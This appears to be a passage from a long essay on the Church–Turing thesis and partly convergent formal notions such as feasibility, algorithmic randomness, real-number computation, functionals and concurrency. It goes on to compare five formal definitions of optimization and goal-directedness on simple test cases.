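In 2013, the American philosopher Saul Kripke started from logic instead, without assuming limits on eyesight or memory. He argued that a calculation is a deduction whose premises are the instructions. For example, the two equations for addition given earlier imply that 2 + 1 = 3. Kripke then assumed Hilbert's thesis, that one can state the steps of any mathematical argument in first-order logic with identity.

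The rest of the argument is a mathematical proof. If the result of a calculation follows from the instructions in first-order logic, then by Gödel's completeness theorem it has a formal proof. Turing had shown in 1936 that a machine can list everything provable in first-order logic. The machine can therefore search the list until the result appears, so the function is Turing-computable. Turing's second argument for the thesis was similar. It improved on Church's argument, which assumed that each rule of a logical system is recursive, because Turing chose a particular system and described a machine for it.

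Kripke's argument depends on the restriction to first-order logic. In second-order logic, which also allows statements about all properties of numbers, a finite list of axioms implies every true statement of arithmetic. The axioms would then imply the answer to every case of the halting problem, though no procedure could find all these answers by listing proofs. The name "Hilbert's thesis" is misleading, because Hilbert considered second-order logic indispensable.

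The computer scientist Michael Rabin called the argument circular because Kripke takes for granted that a Turing machine can check proofs. Someone who doubts the Church–Turing thesis could imagine a stronger machine, and a stronger logic whose proofs only that machine could check. The argument is not circular for first-order logic, because Turing's machine for that logic exists whether or not the thesis is true. Rabin's possibility is better understood as a way Hilbert's thesis could be false. When discussing machine programs, Kripke said he would not regard something as a computation if one could not express its steps in first-order logic, a condition that protects his conclusion partly by restricting what counts as a computation.

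### Was the notion already exact?

Kleene thought that nobody could prove the thesis, because the notion of effective calculability is vague. Mendelson answered in 1990 that everyone already accepts a proof of half of it, that a clerk can calculate every recursive function. Vagueness alone therefore doesn't rule out a proof. But the other half, that every function a clerk can calculate is recursive, is harder to prove because it depends on the limits of what counts as effectively calculable.

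Gödel believed that the concept of a mechanical procedure was already sharp before 1936, but that people "had not perceived" it sharply until Turing gave them the right perspective. He called Turing's definition "both correct and unique", and thought it impossible that anyone who understood the question and knew the definition would choose a different concept.

Shapiro argued in 2006 that in the 1930s the notion of computability had what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture, meaning that its established use left some possible cases undecided. Waismann asked whether an animal that looked like a cat but grew to a gigantic size would still be a cat. Our use of the word does not settle the matter, because nobody has had to decide it. On Shapiro's account, the work of Turing and others made "computable" exact by settling questions that earlier use had left open.

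Several such questions have come up. Church worried about whether a calculation is effective if nobody can prove constructively that it will end. Kalmár was willing to call a function calculable even if each input needed a different method. Some early critics thought that Turing's definition included too much. Kalmár went further than Shapiro and concluded that concepts like calculability must never be defined exactly, because what they cover will keep changing as mathematics develops.

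Turing's remarks are closer to Shapiro's view than to Gödel's. He compared the phrase "systematic method" with the word "vegetable", and wrote in 1954 that a closely related thesis has a status "between a theorem and a definition". Gödel's view explains why Turing's analysis persuaded people so quickly and why no rival definition has replaced it. It less easily explains why Kalmár, who knew Turing's definition well, still preferred a broader notion. Shapiro's view can explain both facts. Hilbert's question required one fixed list of instructions for all inputs, with no limit on time or paper, and once people had agreed on those conditions, Turing's argument left little room for a different answer. If this is right, an ordinary word with no exact meaning can acquire an exact definition, but people must first agree on what they need the definition for.

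## Formal concepts that converged only in part

Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to repeat the success of the 1930s with several notions close to computability. In the five cases below, some of the definitions agree and others do not.

### Feasible computation

An effective procedure can be too slow to use, like the truth-table test for a formula with 100 letters. In the mid-1960s Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately proposed an exact definition of feasible problems, those that people can solve in a realistic time. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis is that a problem is feasible exactly when some polynomial-time procedure solves it. A procedure runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed numbers c and k, it stops within c × nᵏ steps on every input of n symbols.

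Exact step counts depend on the machine. To check whether a string reads the same backwards, a machine with two tapes can copy the string onto the second tape, return to the start of the first, and compare the two in opposite directions, which takes about 3n steps. A one-tape machine has to carry symbols back and forth, so it needs on the order of n² steps. But a one-tape machine can always imitate t steps of a machine with several tapes in about t² steps, and the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. The class of polynomial-time problems is therefore the same for both, and it is also the same for machines with numbered memory cells. In 2014 Beniamino Accattoli and Ugo Dal Lago proved the corresponding result for the lambda calculus, with time measured by the number of leftmost beta-reductions.

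These results hold only for machines that do a limited amount of work in each step. A machine that multiplies numbers of any size in one step can start from 2 and square it n times, producing a number with more than 2ⁿ binary digits in n steps. Theorists exclude such machines by counting a multiplication as more steps when the numbers have more digits.

The extended Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine, perhaps one that can toss coins, can simulate any physically possible computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. Peter Shor challenged this thesis in 1994 with a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring whole numbers on a quantum computer.

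Shor's procedure factors a number by finding the period of a sequence of remainders. To factor 15, we can choose a number that has no factor in common with it, such as 7, and divide the powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then repeat, so the period is 4. Halfway through the period the remainder is 4, and 4² leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 15. So 15 divides 4² − 1, which equals (4 − 1)(4 + 1), and this gives the factors 3 and 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, the period can be far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can find it in polynomial time, while the running time of the best known methods for ordinary machines grows faster than any polynomial.

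Quantum computers are consistent with the original Church–Turing thesis, because a Turing machine can simulate them given enough time. The extended thesis would be false if large quantum computers can be built and ordinary machines have no fast way to simulate them, but nobody has proved the second condition. The main models of quantum computation can simulate one another in polynomial time. There may therefore be two stable classes of feasible problems, one for classical physics and one for quantum physics.

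Neither class closely fits the ordinary meaning of "feasible". A procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as feasible, though nobody could use it. The simplex method for planning problems takes exponentially many steps on some specially constructed inputs, but industry has relied on it for decades.

### Random sequences

A fair coin is as likely to produce 0000000000 as 0110100010, but only the second looks random. An infinite sequence can be defined as random if it has certain properties that coin tosses have with probability 1, such as containing half 0s in the long run. The definition can't require all such properties, because every sequence lacks at least one of them, the property of differing from that very sequence. Church suggested using computability to restrict which properties are required, and *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (Franklin and Porter, 2020) describes three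 ways of doing this.

The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf used statistical tests. A test consists of sets U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, where the probability that coin tosses produce a member of Uᵢ is at most 2⁻ⁱ. A single procedure must list, for each set, the finite beginnings that put a sequence in it. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to all the sets. For example, Uᵢ could contain the sequences whose even-numbered digits are all 0 up to digit 2i. A sequence then fails the test if all its even-numbered digits are 0. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every such test.

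The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov approached randomness through compression, defining the complexity of a finite string as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print 50,000 1s, but a program that prints the results of 50,000 coin tosses almost certainly has to be nearly as long as the list of results. The natural requirement for a random infinite sequence is that, for some constant c, its first n digits have a complexity of at least n − c for every n. Martin-Löf showed that no sequence meets this requirement. Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin then changed the definition of complexity so that no program may be the beginning of another. Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that, under the new definition, the sequences that meet the requirement are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones.

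Schnorr's own approach used betting. A gambler bets on each digit in turn at fair odds. If d(σ) is the gambler's capital after the digits σ, fairness means that

d(σ) = (d(σ0) + d(σ1))/2

A strategy succeeds on a sequence if the gambler's capital eventually exceeds every bound. For example, if every second digit is 0, the gambler can double the capital at each of those digits by staking all of it on 0. Schnorr considered the strategies whose capital a machine can approximate from below, and proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when none of them succeeds on it.

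Typicality, incompressibility and unpredictability are very different ideas, so the agreement between definitions of randomness based on them looks much like the agreement between definitions of computability in the 1930s. *Randomness* (2015) reports that some researchers accept a "Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis", modeled on the Church–Turing thesis, and consider the problem of defining randomness solved.

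Schnorr objected that if a machine can approximate the capital only from below, the gambler never knows how close the approximation is. Requiring that a machine can calculate the capital to any accuracy lets more sequences pass and defines computable randomness. He also objected that a gambler's winnings might grow too slowly for anyone ever to notice. Counting only winnings that grow at some computable rate gives a still wider notion, Schnorr randomness. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random. Nies notes in *Almost everywhere theorems* (2012) that neither implication can be reversed.

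André Nies, Frank Stephan and Sebastiaan Terwijn showed that the three definitions can differ only on high sequences. A sequence is high if a machine that can look up its digits can compute a function that eventually outgrows every computable function. Every high sequence has the same computational power as some sequence that is computably random but not Martin-Löf random, and as another that is Schnorr random but not computably random.

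One can also argue that Martin-Löf's definition includes too much. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a certain universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. Its binary digits are Martin-Löf random, but anyone who knew them could solve the halting problem. Stronger tests exclude Ω. In 1981 Stuart Kurtz defined an infinite series of stricter and stricter notions of randomness, whose tests use the answers to harder and harder unsolvable problems. Each level excludes sequences that the previous one included. Computability has no such series, because one cannot diagonalize out of the partial recursive functions.

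Porter (2016), in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness*, rejects the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis and its rivals, and argues against judging a definition of randomness by how well it captures an intuitive conception. The agreement between definitions based on tests, compression and betting gives little help in choosing one notion of randomness over another, because Schnorr randomness also has equivalent definitions of all three kinds.

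Porter proposes judging a definition of randomness by whether it captures a notion of "almost everywhere typicality", which connects randomness with classical theorems that hold at almost every point. One such theorem is that a function that never decreases has a definite slope at almost every point. Vasco Brattka, Joseph Miller and Nies proved that a point's binary digits are computably random exactly when every computable function of this kind has a slope there. For computable functions that may rise and fall, but only by a finite total amount, the corresponding points are the Martin-Löf random ones. On this approach, the rival definitions answer different questions, and none has to be the correct definition of randomness.

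### Computing with real numbers

A real number such as π has infinitely many digits, so a machine cannot read them all before answering. In computable analysis, a machine computes a function f by reading better and better rational approximations to a number x and printing better and better approximations to f(x). Longley (2003), in *Notions of Computability at Higher Types I*, describes the version developed by Klaus Weihrauch and his colleagues, which uses Turing machines with infinite input and output tapes.

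The exponential function eˣ is computable in this sense. To find eˣ to a given accuracy, the machine reads a close enough approximation of x and adds up enough terms of the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + ….

The step function, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others, is not computable. Suppose the machine receives the approximations 0, 0, 0 and so on for x = 0. At some point it must print an approximation greater than 1/2, because the correct value is 1. By then it has read x only to limited accuracy, say to within one billionth. The same approximations would fit a negative number very close to 0, for which the correct value is 0, so the machine's answer for that number is wrong. This argument applies to every jump, so only continuous functions are computable.

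Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale proposed a different model in 1989. They wanted a theory of numerical methods, such as Newton's method for solving equations, which are usually described using exact real numbers. A Blum–Shub–Smale machine stores any real number in a single register. In one step it can add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers, or check whether one is less than the other.

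The step function now takes a single comparison, but eˣ is no longer computable. A calculation that halts has performed finitely many operations, so its result is one polynomial in x divided by another. The outcomes of the comparisons determine which polynomials these are. There are only countably many finite sequences of outcomes but uncountably many real numbers, so a single pair of polynomials p and q would have to give the correct value of eˣ for infinitely many x. But the equation eˣ = p(x)/q(x) has only finitely many solutions. The machine can calculate any finite number of terms of the series for eˣ, but no program can halt with the exact value for every x.

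Each model therefore computes a simple function that the other does not. The two compute the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers if the Blum–Shub–Smale machine uses only rational constants. If it can use any real constant, it can read the answers to the halting problem from the digits of a suitable constant. The first quantum Turing machines could do the same with their amplitudes.

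Computable analysis also depends on its notation. A machine that reads and prints ordinary decimals cannot multiply by 3. While it reads 0.333…, it cannot determine whether the result should begin with 0 or 1, because a later 2 would make the product less than 1 and a later 4 would make it greater. Representing numbers by approximations with a stated error avoids this difficulty.

### Functions that take functions as inputs

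A functional is a function that takes other functions as inputs. Integration, for example, takes a function and returns an area. Longley lists the decisions that anyone defining "computable functional" has to make. The inputs may be all functions of some kind or only the computable ones. The machine may have access to the program for an input function or only to the function's values. It may have to get those values one at a time, or it may be able to get several at once. Longley sees no clear informal notion that could settle these questions, partly because there are several informal ideas of what a function is.

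Two functionals show that some of the decisions are incompatible. Both involve infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, written f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on. A machine that calculates a whole number F(f) can read only finitely many digits of f before it answers. For example, F(f) = f(0) + f(f(0)) depends on at most the first two digits, since f(0) is either 0 or 1. If F has a value for every sequence, some fixed number of digits is enough for all of them. The fan functional Φ takes F and returns the smallest such number, which is 2 in the example. Given a description of how finite beginnings determine the values of F, a machine can calculate Φ(F) by trying longer and longer beginnings until all those of some length determine its value, and then checking whether fewer digits would be enough.

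Now suppose that only computable sequences count as inputs. The other functional, Z, is based on a construction of Kleene's. Call a finite string bad if, for some position n in it, program number n, run on input n, outputs the digit in that position within as many steps as the string has digits. Let Z(f) be the length of the shortest bad beginning of f. If f is computable, some program e computes it. That program outputs f(e) on input e, so every long enough beginning of f is bad, and Z(f) has a value.

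But some strings of every length are not bad, because one can choose each digit to differ from the program's output. Adding endless 0s to such a string gives a computable sequence, so Z takes arbitrarily large values. If the first n digits always determined Z's value, Z could take at most 2ⁿ values. So no fixed number of digits is enough, and Φ(Z) has no value.

If every functional must have a value for every input, Φ and Z cannot belong to the same system. Longley calls the general result an "anti-Church's thesis": no system of total computable functionals includes both those that act on all continuous inputs and those that act only on computable ones. Allowing functionals to have no value for some inputs removes this conflict but leaves others. For example, a machine that can run two computations side by side can give an answer as soon as either one ends, but a machine that must run them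 in order may run the first one forever and never reach the second.

The definitions still converge, but on a few notions instead of one. Longley counts about six natural notions of computable functional, each with several equivalent definitions. In *Robust computability notions for types arising in classical analysis* (Longley, 2017), he adds that under mild conditions very different programming languages define the same total functionals. In *Robust computability notions for higher types arising in classical analysis* (Longley, 2018), he names three systems of total functionals that arise from a wide class of languages: continuous operations on continuous inputs, computable operations on continuous inputs, and computable operations on computable inputs.

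### Concurrent processes

Concurrent processes run side by side and affect one another, like the programs that handle a bank's cash machines. Many are not meant to halt, so a function from inputs to outputs does not describe them well. Computer scientists have described them with Petri nets, which are diagrams of events and the conditions they depend on, and with process calculi, which are small formal languages for processes that exchange messages.

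Robin Milner created several calculi for concurrent systems and hoped to find one that would do for concurrency what the lambda calculus did for functions. Abramsky (2014), in *What are the fundamental structures of concurrency?*, reports that no such calculus has emerged and that it is too easy to invent another variant. He borrows a comparison from the mathematician André Weil, who said that finding the right definitions in algebraic number theory was like carving hard rock, while making them in another field was like sculpting with snow. Abramsky considers concurrency close to the snow, with no agreed notion of a calculus that can express everything it should.

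In 1997 Catuscia Palamidessi proved that two versions of the pi-calculus, a process calculus, differ in whether two identical processes can be guaranteed to agree on which of them is the leader. In one version, a process can offer both to send a message and to receive one, and whichever exchange happens first cancels the other offer. If both processes make such an offer, a single exchange makes one the sender and the other the receiver, and the sender can become the leader. In the other version, processes send messages without waiting for a receiver and cannot make such mixed offers. Whatever one process does, the other can then do too, so the two may stay alike forever and never choose a leader.

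Both versions can simulate every Turing machine, so they compute the same functions on whole numbers. Palamidessi's result means that no translation from the version with mixed offers into the other can both keep identical processes identical and preserve the guarantee that they reach a decision. Others have found translations that meet weaker conditions, but researchers do not generally agree on what a translation between calculi must preserve.

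Researchers do not agree on when two processes are the same either. One process might do a and b side by side, while another does them one after the other in either order. Many process calculi treat the two as equal because an observer sees the same sequences of events. Petri nets distinguish them because only in the second process does one event have to wait for the other. Nielsen and Sassone's *Petri Nets and Other Models of Concurrency* relates Petri nets mathematically to several other models, so partial translations do exist. Abramsky also considers the field's shared methods a real success, and points to their use in security and biology.

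### Conditions that favored convergence

Comparing these cases with computability suggests five conditions that favor convergence. They generalize from six examples, and different examples might suggest other conditions.

- **An agreed domain.** Everyone in the 1930s was classifying functions on whole numbers, or questions that one can easily turn into such functions.
- **Translations in both directions.** One can translate programs between any two of the definitions.
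- **Closure under natural extensions.** The known ways of extending the class of computable functions add nothing to it.
- **An analysis that bounds the informal notion.** Turing's limits on the clerk provided one.
- **Separate routes.** People who were working on different problems arrived at the same class.

| Notion | Conditions it lacked |
|---|---|
| Feasible computation | A bounding analysis, because nothing in the idea of a realistic time tells us which running times to allow; a known polynomial-time translation from quantum to ordinary machines |
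| Random sequences | Closure, because stronger tests keep producing stricter notions; an analysis of which tests a random sequence has to pass |
| Real numbers | An agreed domain, because one model works with exact numbers and the other with approximations |
| Functionals | An agreed domain, because the inputs may be all continuous functions or only computable ones; closure, because a total system that contains Z cannot also contain Φ |
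| Concurrent processes | An agreed domain, because researchers differ on when two processes are the same; translations that preserve everything that matters; a bounding analysis |

These conditions differ in how much they explain. Having translations in both directions is nearly the same as convergence, so their absence describes a failure to converge more than it explains one. The bounding analysis cannot explain the first agreement of the 1930s, which came before Turing's paper. It matters more for whether people should trust a definition once they have it. Disagreement about the domain seems the most damaging, since it affects the three cases in which the definitions differ most.

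In all five cases, the definitions came from separate lines of work. Cobham and Edmonds worked independently, and the definitions of randomness came from statistics, programming and gambling. Researchers also approached real numbers, functionals and concurrent processes from several directions. Agency has many independently motivated definitions too, but these cases show that this is no sign that they will turn out to be equivalent.

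## Formal definitions of optimization and goal-directedness

Some researchers hope to define agency formally, as the logicians of the 1930s defined effective procedures. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, makes the comparison in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. The Church–Turing thesis helped people understand what computers can and cannot do, and Altair wants a mathematical account of agents that would do the same for AI systems. He keeps a list of examples that a good definition should handle, including humans, biological evolution, a ball rolling down a hill, and a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle.

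Five proposals, published between 2008 and 2024, are exact enough to test on the following cases: a ball rolling into a bowl, a bottle cap, a thermostat, a chess program, and a lookup table that lists the chess program's move for every position. Nobody could build the table, since chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions. But the program and the table compute the same function, so a definition that distinguishes them must depend on more than behavior.

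### Optimization power

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed measuring how small a target a process hits. *Measuring Optimization Power* requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by preference, and a probability for each outcome in the absence of optimization. If all outcomes are equally likely, the optimization power in bits is

−log₂(outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one ÷ all outcomes)

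Suppose there are 1,024 outcomes and the process reaches the eighth best. The share of outcomes at least as good as that one is 8/1,024, or 1/2⁷, so the process has exerted 7 bits of optimization. Reaching the best outcome would take 10 bits.

Any outcome ranks highly under some ordering of outcomes. If 30 coin tosses produce a jumble of heads and tails, a ranking that puts exactly that sequence first credits the coin with 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky proposes treating something as an optimizer only if stating its preferences and its power shortens the total description of what one observes. Stating the jumbled sequence as a preference takes about 30 bits, so it saves nothing. He adds that there must be no better description that avoids talk of optimization. For example, one can describe a coin that always comes up heads without attributing a preference to it.

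These conditions depend on the observer. Yudkowsky notes that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human's behavior as it would the moving parts of a machine, without referring to the human's goals. The proposal therefore combines a number that anyone can calculate from a ranking with a test of whether the ranking is worth using.

One reader of the post objected to using the number as evidence. If we know that any optimizer in the area would exert at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is right. To judge whether an optimizer is present, we also need to know what one would probably have achieved.

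### Optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition requires no ranking and no separate optimizer. Flint applies it to whole physical systems. When people build a house, for example, the system includes the builders, the materials and the site. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day.

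A computer program can find the square root of 2 by starting with a guess x and repeatedly adjusting it to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If each adjustment is a tenth of the slope, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.4, then 1.422, then 1.409, and eventually 1.414. If someone overwrites the current guess with 1.2, the program still ends at 1.414. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414 instead, so the basin of attraction around 1.414 has limits. Billiard balls don't tend toward a particular end state in this way, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

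Flint's definition rules out some systems, such as the billiard balls, but he sees the difference between systems that optimize and systems that don't as a continuous gradient of robustness, not a yes or no. He describes three ways in which optimizing systems differ:

- **Robustness** is the number and size of the disturbances that the system can absorb.
- **Duality** is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes. A robot moving a vase divides clearly, and a growing tree does not.
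- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can redirect the robot, but no tiny change makes a ball roll to a different place in a valley.

One must still choose the system's boundary and how to describe its states. An unevenly heated metal bar settles to an even temperature from almost any starting pattern. If the states are patterns of temperature, the bar is an optimizing system with a very small target. But nearly all arrangements of the bar's atoms look like an even temperature, so if those are the states, the target is almost as large as the basin. Flint counts states in this second way to argue that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

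The same problem affects the ball in the bowl. As the ball slows, friction turns its energy into heat, which spreads among a huge number of atoms. The set of possible states shrinks only if one tracks the ball and ignores the heat. Yudkowsky acknowledges a similar dependence in his own proposal, in which an optimizer removes disorder from the things that matter to its goal by adding disorder to things that don't.

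### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can explain a system by its physical makeup or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called the second approach the intentional stance and thought it justified when it helps us predict what the system will do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this into a calculation.

They start with a system whose inputs and outputs are already known. A device is a rule that says directly which output follows which inputs. An agent is a goal together with the behavior that best achieves it, apart from occasional mistakes. Let D be the average probability that the devices give to the observed behavior, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand, and let G be the corresponding average for the agents. If the two kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

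P(agent | behavior) = G/(G + D)

For example, if G is 1/100 and D is 1/900, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.9. The answer is always a degree, and it depends on the boundary, the environment and the starting weights.

The authors tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion different rules. The results mostly match what a person would say:

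| Path of the triangle | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent, by more than 900 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent, by more than 90,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The third path is inefficient but gives stronger evidence of agency than the second, because the balloon is hard to reach and no simple rule leads there. Neither explanation fits the random path well, so classifying it as a "device" means little.

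A more general version would include every computable device and weight each by the length of its program. But one such program could take any goal and work out the best behavior, so a device can imitate any agent by including that program, which adds only a fixed length. The evidence can then favor the agent explanation by at most a fixed amount, however much evidence there is. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for long running times, but this penalty may be so large that everything looks like an agent, and they have to lower the agents' starting weights to compensate. These choices matter for the same reason that the choice of programming language matters in measures of universal intelligence.

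### Agents that respond to consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. For example, a company that sets prices to maximize its profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly will block it, but the rock is not an agent under this definition because its shape does not depend on that effect and would be the same if the pipe were wider.

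Their main example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore leads to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Changing either the ice or the cheese reverses the best choice:

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
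|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A mouse that can learn about these changes will start choosing left. The exact definition uses a causal model with two kinds of variables. Ordinary variables record the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese on one occasion. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes the rule behind it, such as the mouse's policy or the slipperiness of the ice. An experimenter changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and checks whether the policy changes.

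Two more experiments separate goals from means and decisions from other events:

- Stop an outcome from affecting anything else. If the policy still responds to changes in the mechanism for that outcome, the outcome matters to the agent for its own sake. The mouse would ignore the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so its position is only a means.
- Stop the action from affecting anything else. If the policy then stops responding, it had been responding because of what the action leads to, and the action is a decision.

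The result is yes or no. Getting it requires a causal model in which someone has already marked the mechanism variables, and a way for the system to learn about the changes.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, what counts as an agent also depends on whether the system includes the process that created it. An existing thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, when an AI system is trained by trial and error, the training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes.

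### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes or no with a number. They also start from Dennett, and ask how well the assumption that a system pursues a goal predicts what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, takes three steps:

- Choose which variables in a causal model to treat as decisions, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is.
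- For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This covers skilled and unskilled pursuit of the goal without assuming anything more about the behavior.
- Find which of these policies predicts the actual behavior best, and compare it with guessing at random.

For a single decision with n options, this gives

MEG = highest average of [log p(action) − log(1/n)]

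where p is the probability that one of the policies from the second step gives to the action in that situation. For several decisions, one adds up the terms before choosing the best policy.

Suppose a mouse sees the cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives 80% to going toward the cheese. The average natural logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is log(1/2) = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its behavior equally well. The paper mentions that such cases could be given a minus sign.

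Multiplying the utility function by a number or adding a constant does not change the score. The score is zero if the decisions cannot affect the utility. If the goal is unknown, one can try a class of utility functions and take the highest score.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. They made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four. The score relative to the actual goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because many more policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of pursuing it. When the program searched for the best utility function, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The best policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted them well. In the one-square case the search found 34.3, below the 37.8 for the actual goal, so it missed the best utility function, as they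 warn it may.

They also stress that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the target is the system's own actions, every policy that never varies gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would not be very informative.

### The five definitions applied to the same systems

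An asterisk marks a verdict from a proposal's own authors. The other verdicts follow from applying the definitions.

| System | Optimization power | Optimizing system | Agents and devices | Discovering Agents | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Some bits, but a mechanical description is enough | Yes, weakly* | Device (*for a falling stone) | No | Maximum |
| Bottle cap | Many bits, but a mechanical description is enough | No* | Device | No | Zero or maximum, depending on the options |
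| Thermostat | Some bits; borderline | Yes | Borderline* | No*; yes with its designers* | Maximum |
| Chess program | Many bits | Yes, against weaker players | Agent | Only if it can take in new rules | High |
| Lookup table | Same as the program | Yes, but hard to retarget | Same as the program | No; yes with its makers | Same as the program |

The definitions disagree about the ball because reliably ending up in one place satisfies only some of them. Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. MEG gives it the maximum score if one treats the ball's direction as a decision. A ball that starts on the left or the right and always rolls toward the bottom has the same causal structure as the mouse that always finds the cheese. Orseau and colleagues argue that anyone who explains a stone's fall by a goal of reaching the ground must also explain why it follows a parabola, while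 Newton's laws predict the path directly.

Kenton's definition excludes the ball for a different reason. Suppose a spring at the bottom of the bowl throws out every ball that reaches it. The ball still rolls down, because its motion depends on the slope beneath it and not on what happens at the bottom. If someone reshapes the bowl, the ball ends up at the new lowest point, but it follows the same rule of motion as before.

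The definitions make different comparisons, as the bottle cap example shows. Optimization power compares the outcome with what would happen without the cap. If each of 20 water molecules would otherwise have an even chance of escaping, keeping all 20 in the bottle counts as 20 bits of optimization. Flint compares later states with earlier ones. The water begins and ends in the bottle, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside doesn't come back. *Defining optimization* calls the cap the canonical example of a small change that sharply restricts a system's future states without adding an optimizer.

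MEG doesn't give the cap a fixed score, because the cap doesn't obviously have any options and the definition doesn't determine which ones to include. If staying shut is its only option, its score is zero. If we add letting the water out as a second option that it never takes, its score is 0.69.

Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, find it about equally simple to explain a thermostat by the rule "if it is too cold, turn on the heater" or by the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". Flint doesn't say whether a thermostat qualifies under his definition, but a room with a heater and a thermostat fits it, since the room returns to the chosen temperature after someone opens a window. Kenton and colleagues consider a different disturbance, a change in what the thermostat's own signal does. Flint's definition allows a system to fail under some disturbances, but under Kenton's,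 a system's response to this kind of disturbance determines whether it is an agent.

Optimization power, the comparison of agents with devices, and MEG depend only on behavior, so they all give the program and the lookup table the same result. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence. They say the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead is still strongly tempting to explain as an agent, because a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers.

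This verdict may change as more moves are observed. Suppose the program never varies, and the agent explanation leaves two equally good moves open on every turn. The agent explanation then needs 1 extra bit per turn to specify the move, while a device explanation that contains the program's exact code predicts every move. If the code is 100,000 bits long, the device explanation becomes the better one after roughly 100,000 moves. If the possible goals include very detailed ones, a goal could also specify the exact moves, but such a goal would be no simpler than the program.

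Kenton's definition can distinguish the program from the table. Suppose checkmating the opponent now loses the game. A program that stores the rules separately and looks ahead could take in the new rule and play differently. The table has nowhere to put a new rule, so someone would have to replace nearly all of its entries. Flint's definition counts both as optimizing systems if they usually beat their opponent, even after someone moves a few pieces. But they differ in retargetability, because changing one sign in the program's scoring could make it try to lose, while no small change to the table would.

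Optimization power with Yudkowsky's two conditions classifies all five systems the same way as the comparison of agents with devices. The definitions differ most on whether the ball counts and whether the chess player's internal workings matter. A better formula would not remove these differences, because the definitions variously require a good explanation, a reliable result, or a response to consequences.

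### What has been proved about the connections

Yudkowsky's conditions and Orseau's calculation agree because Bayes's rule and the search for a short description are two versions of the same comparison. If each explanation starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits, then the most probable explanation is the one that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. Orseau and colleagues, however, average over many explanations instead of choosing one.

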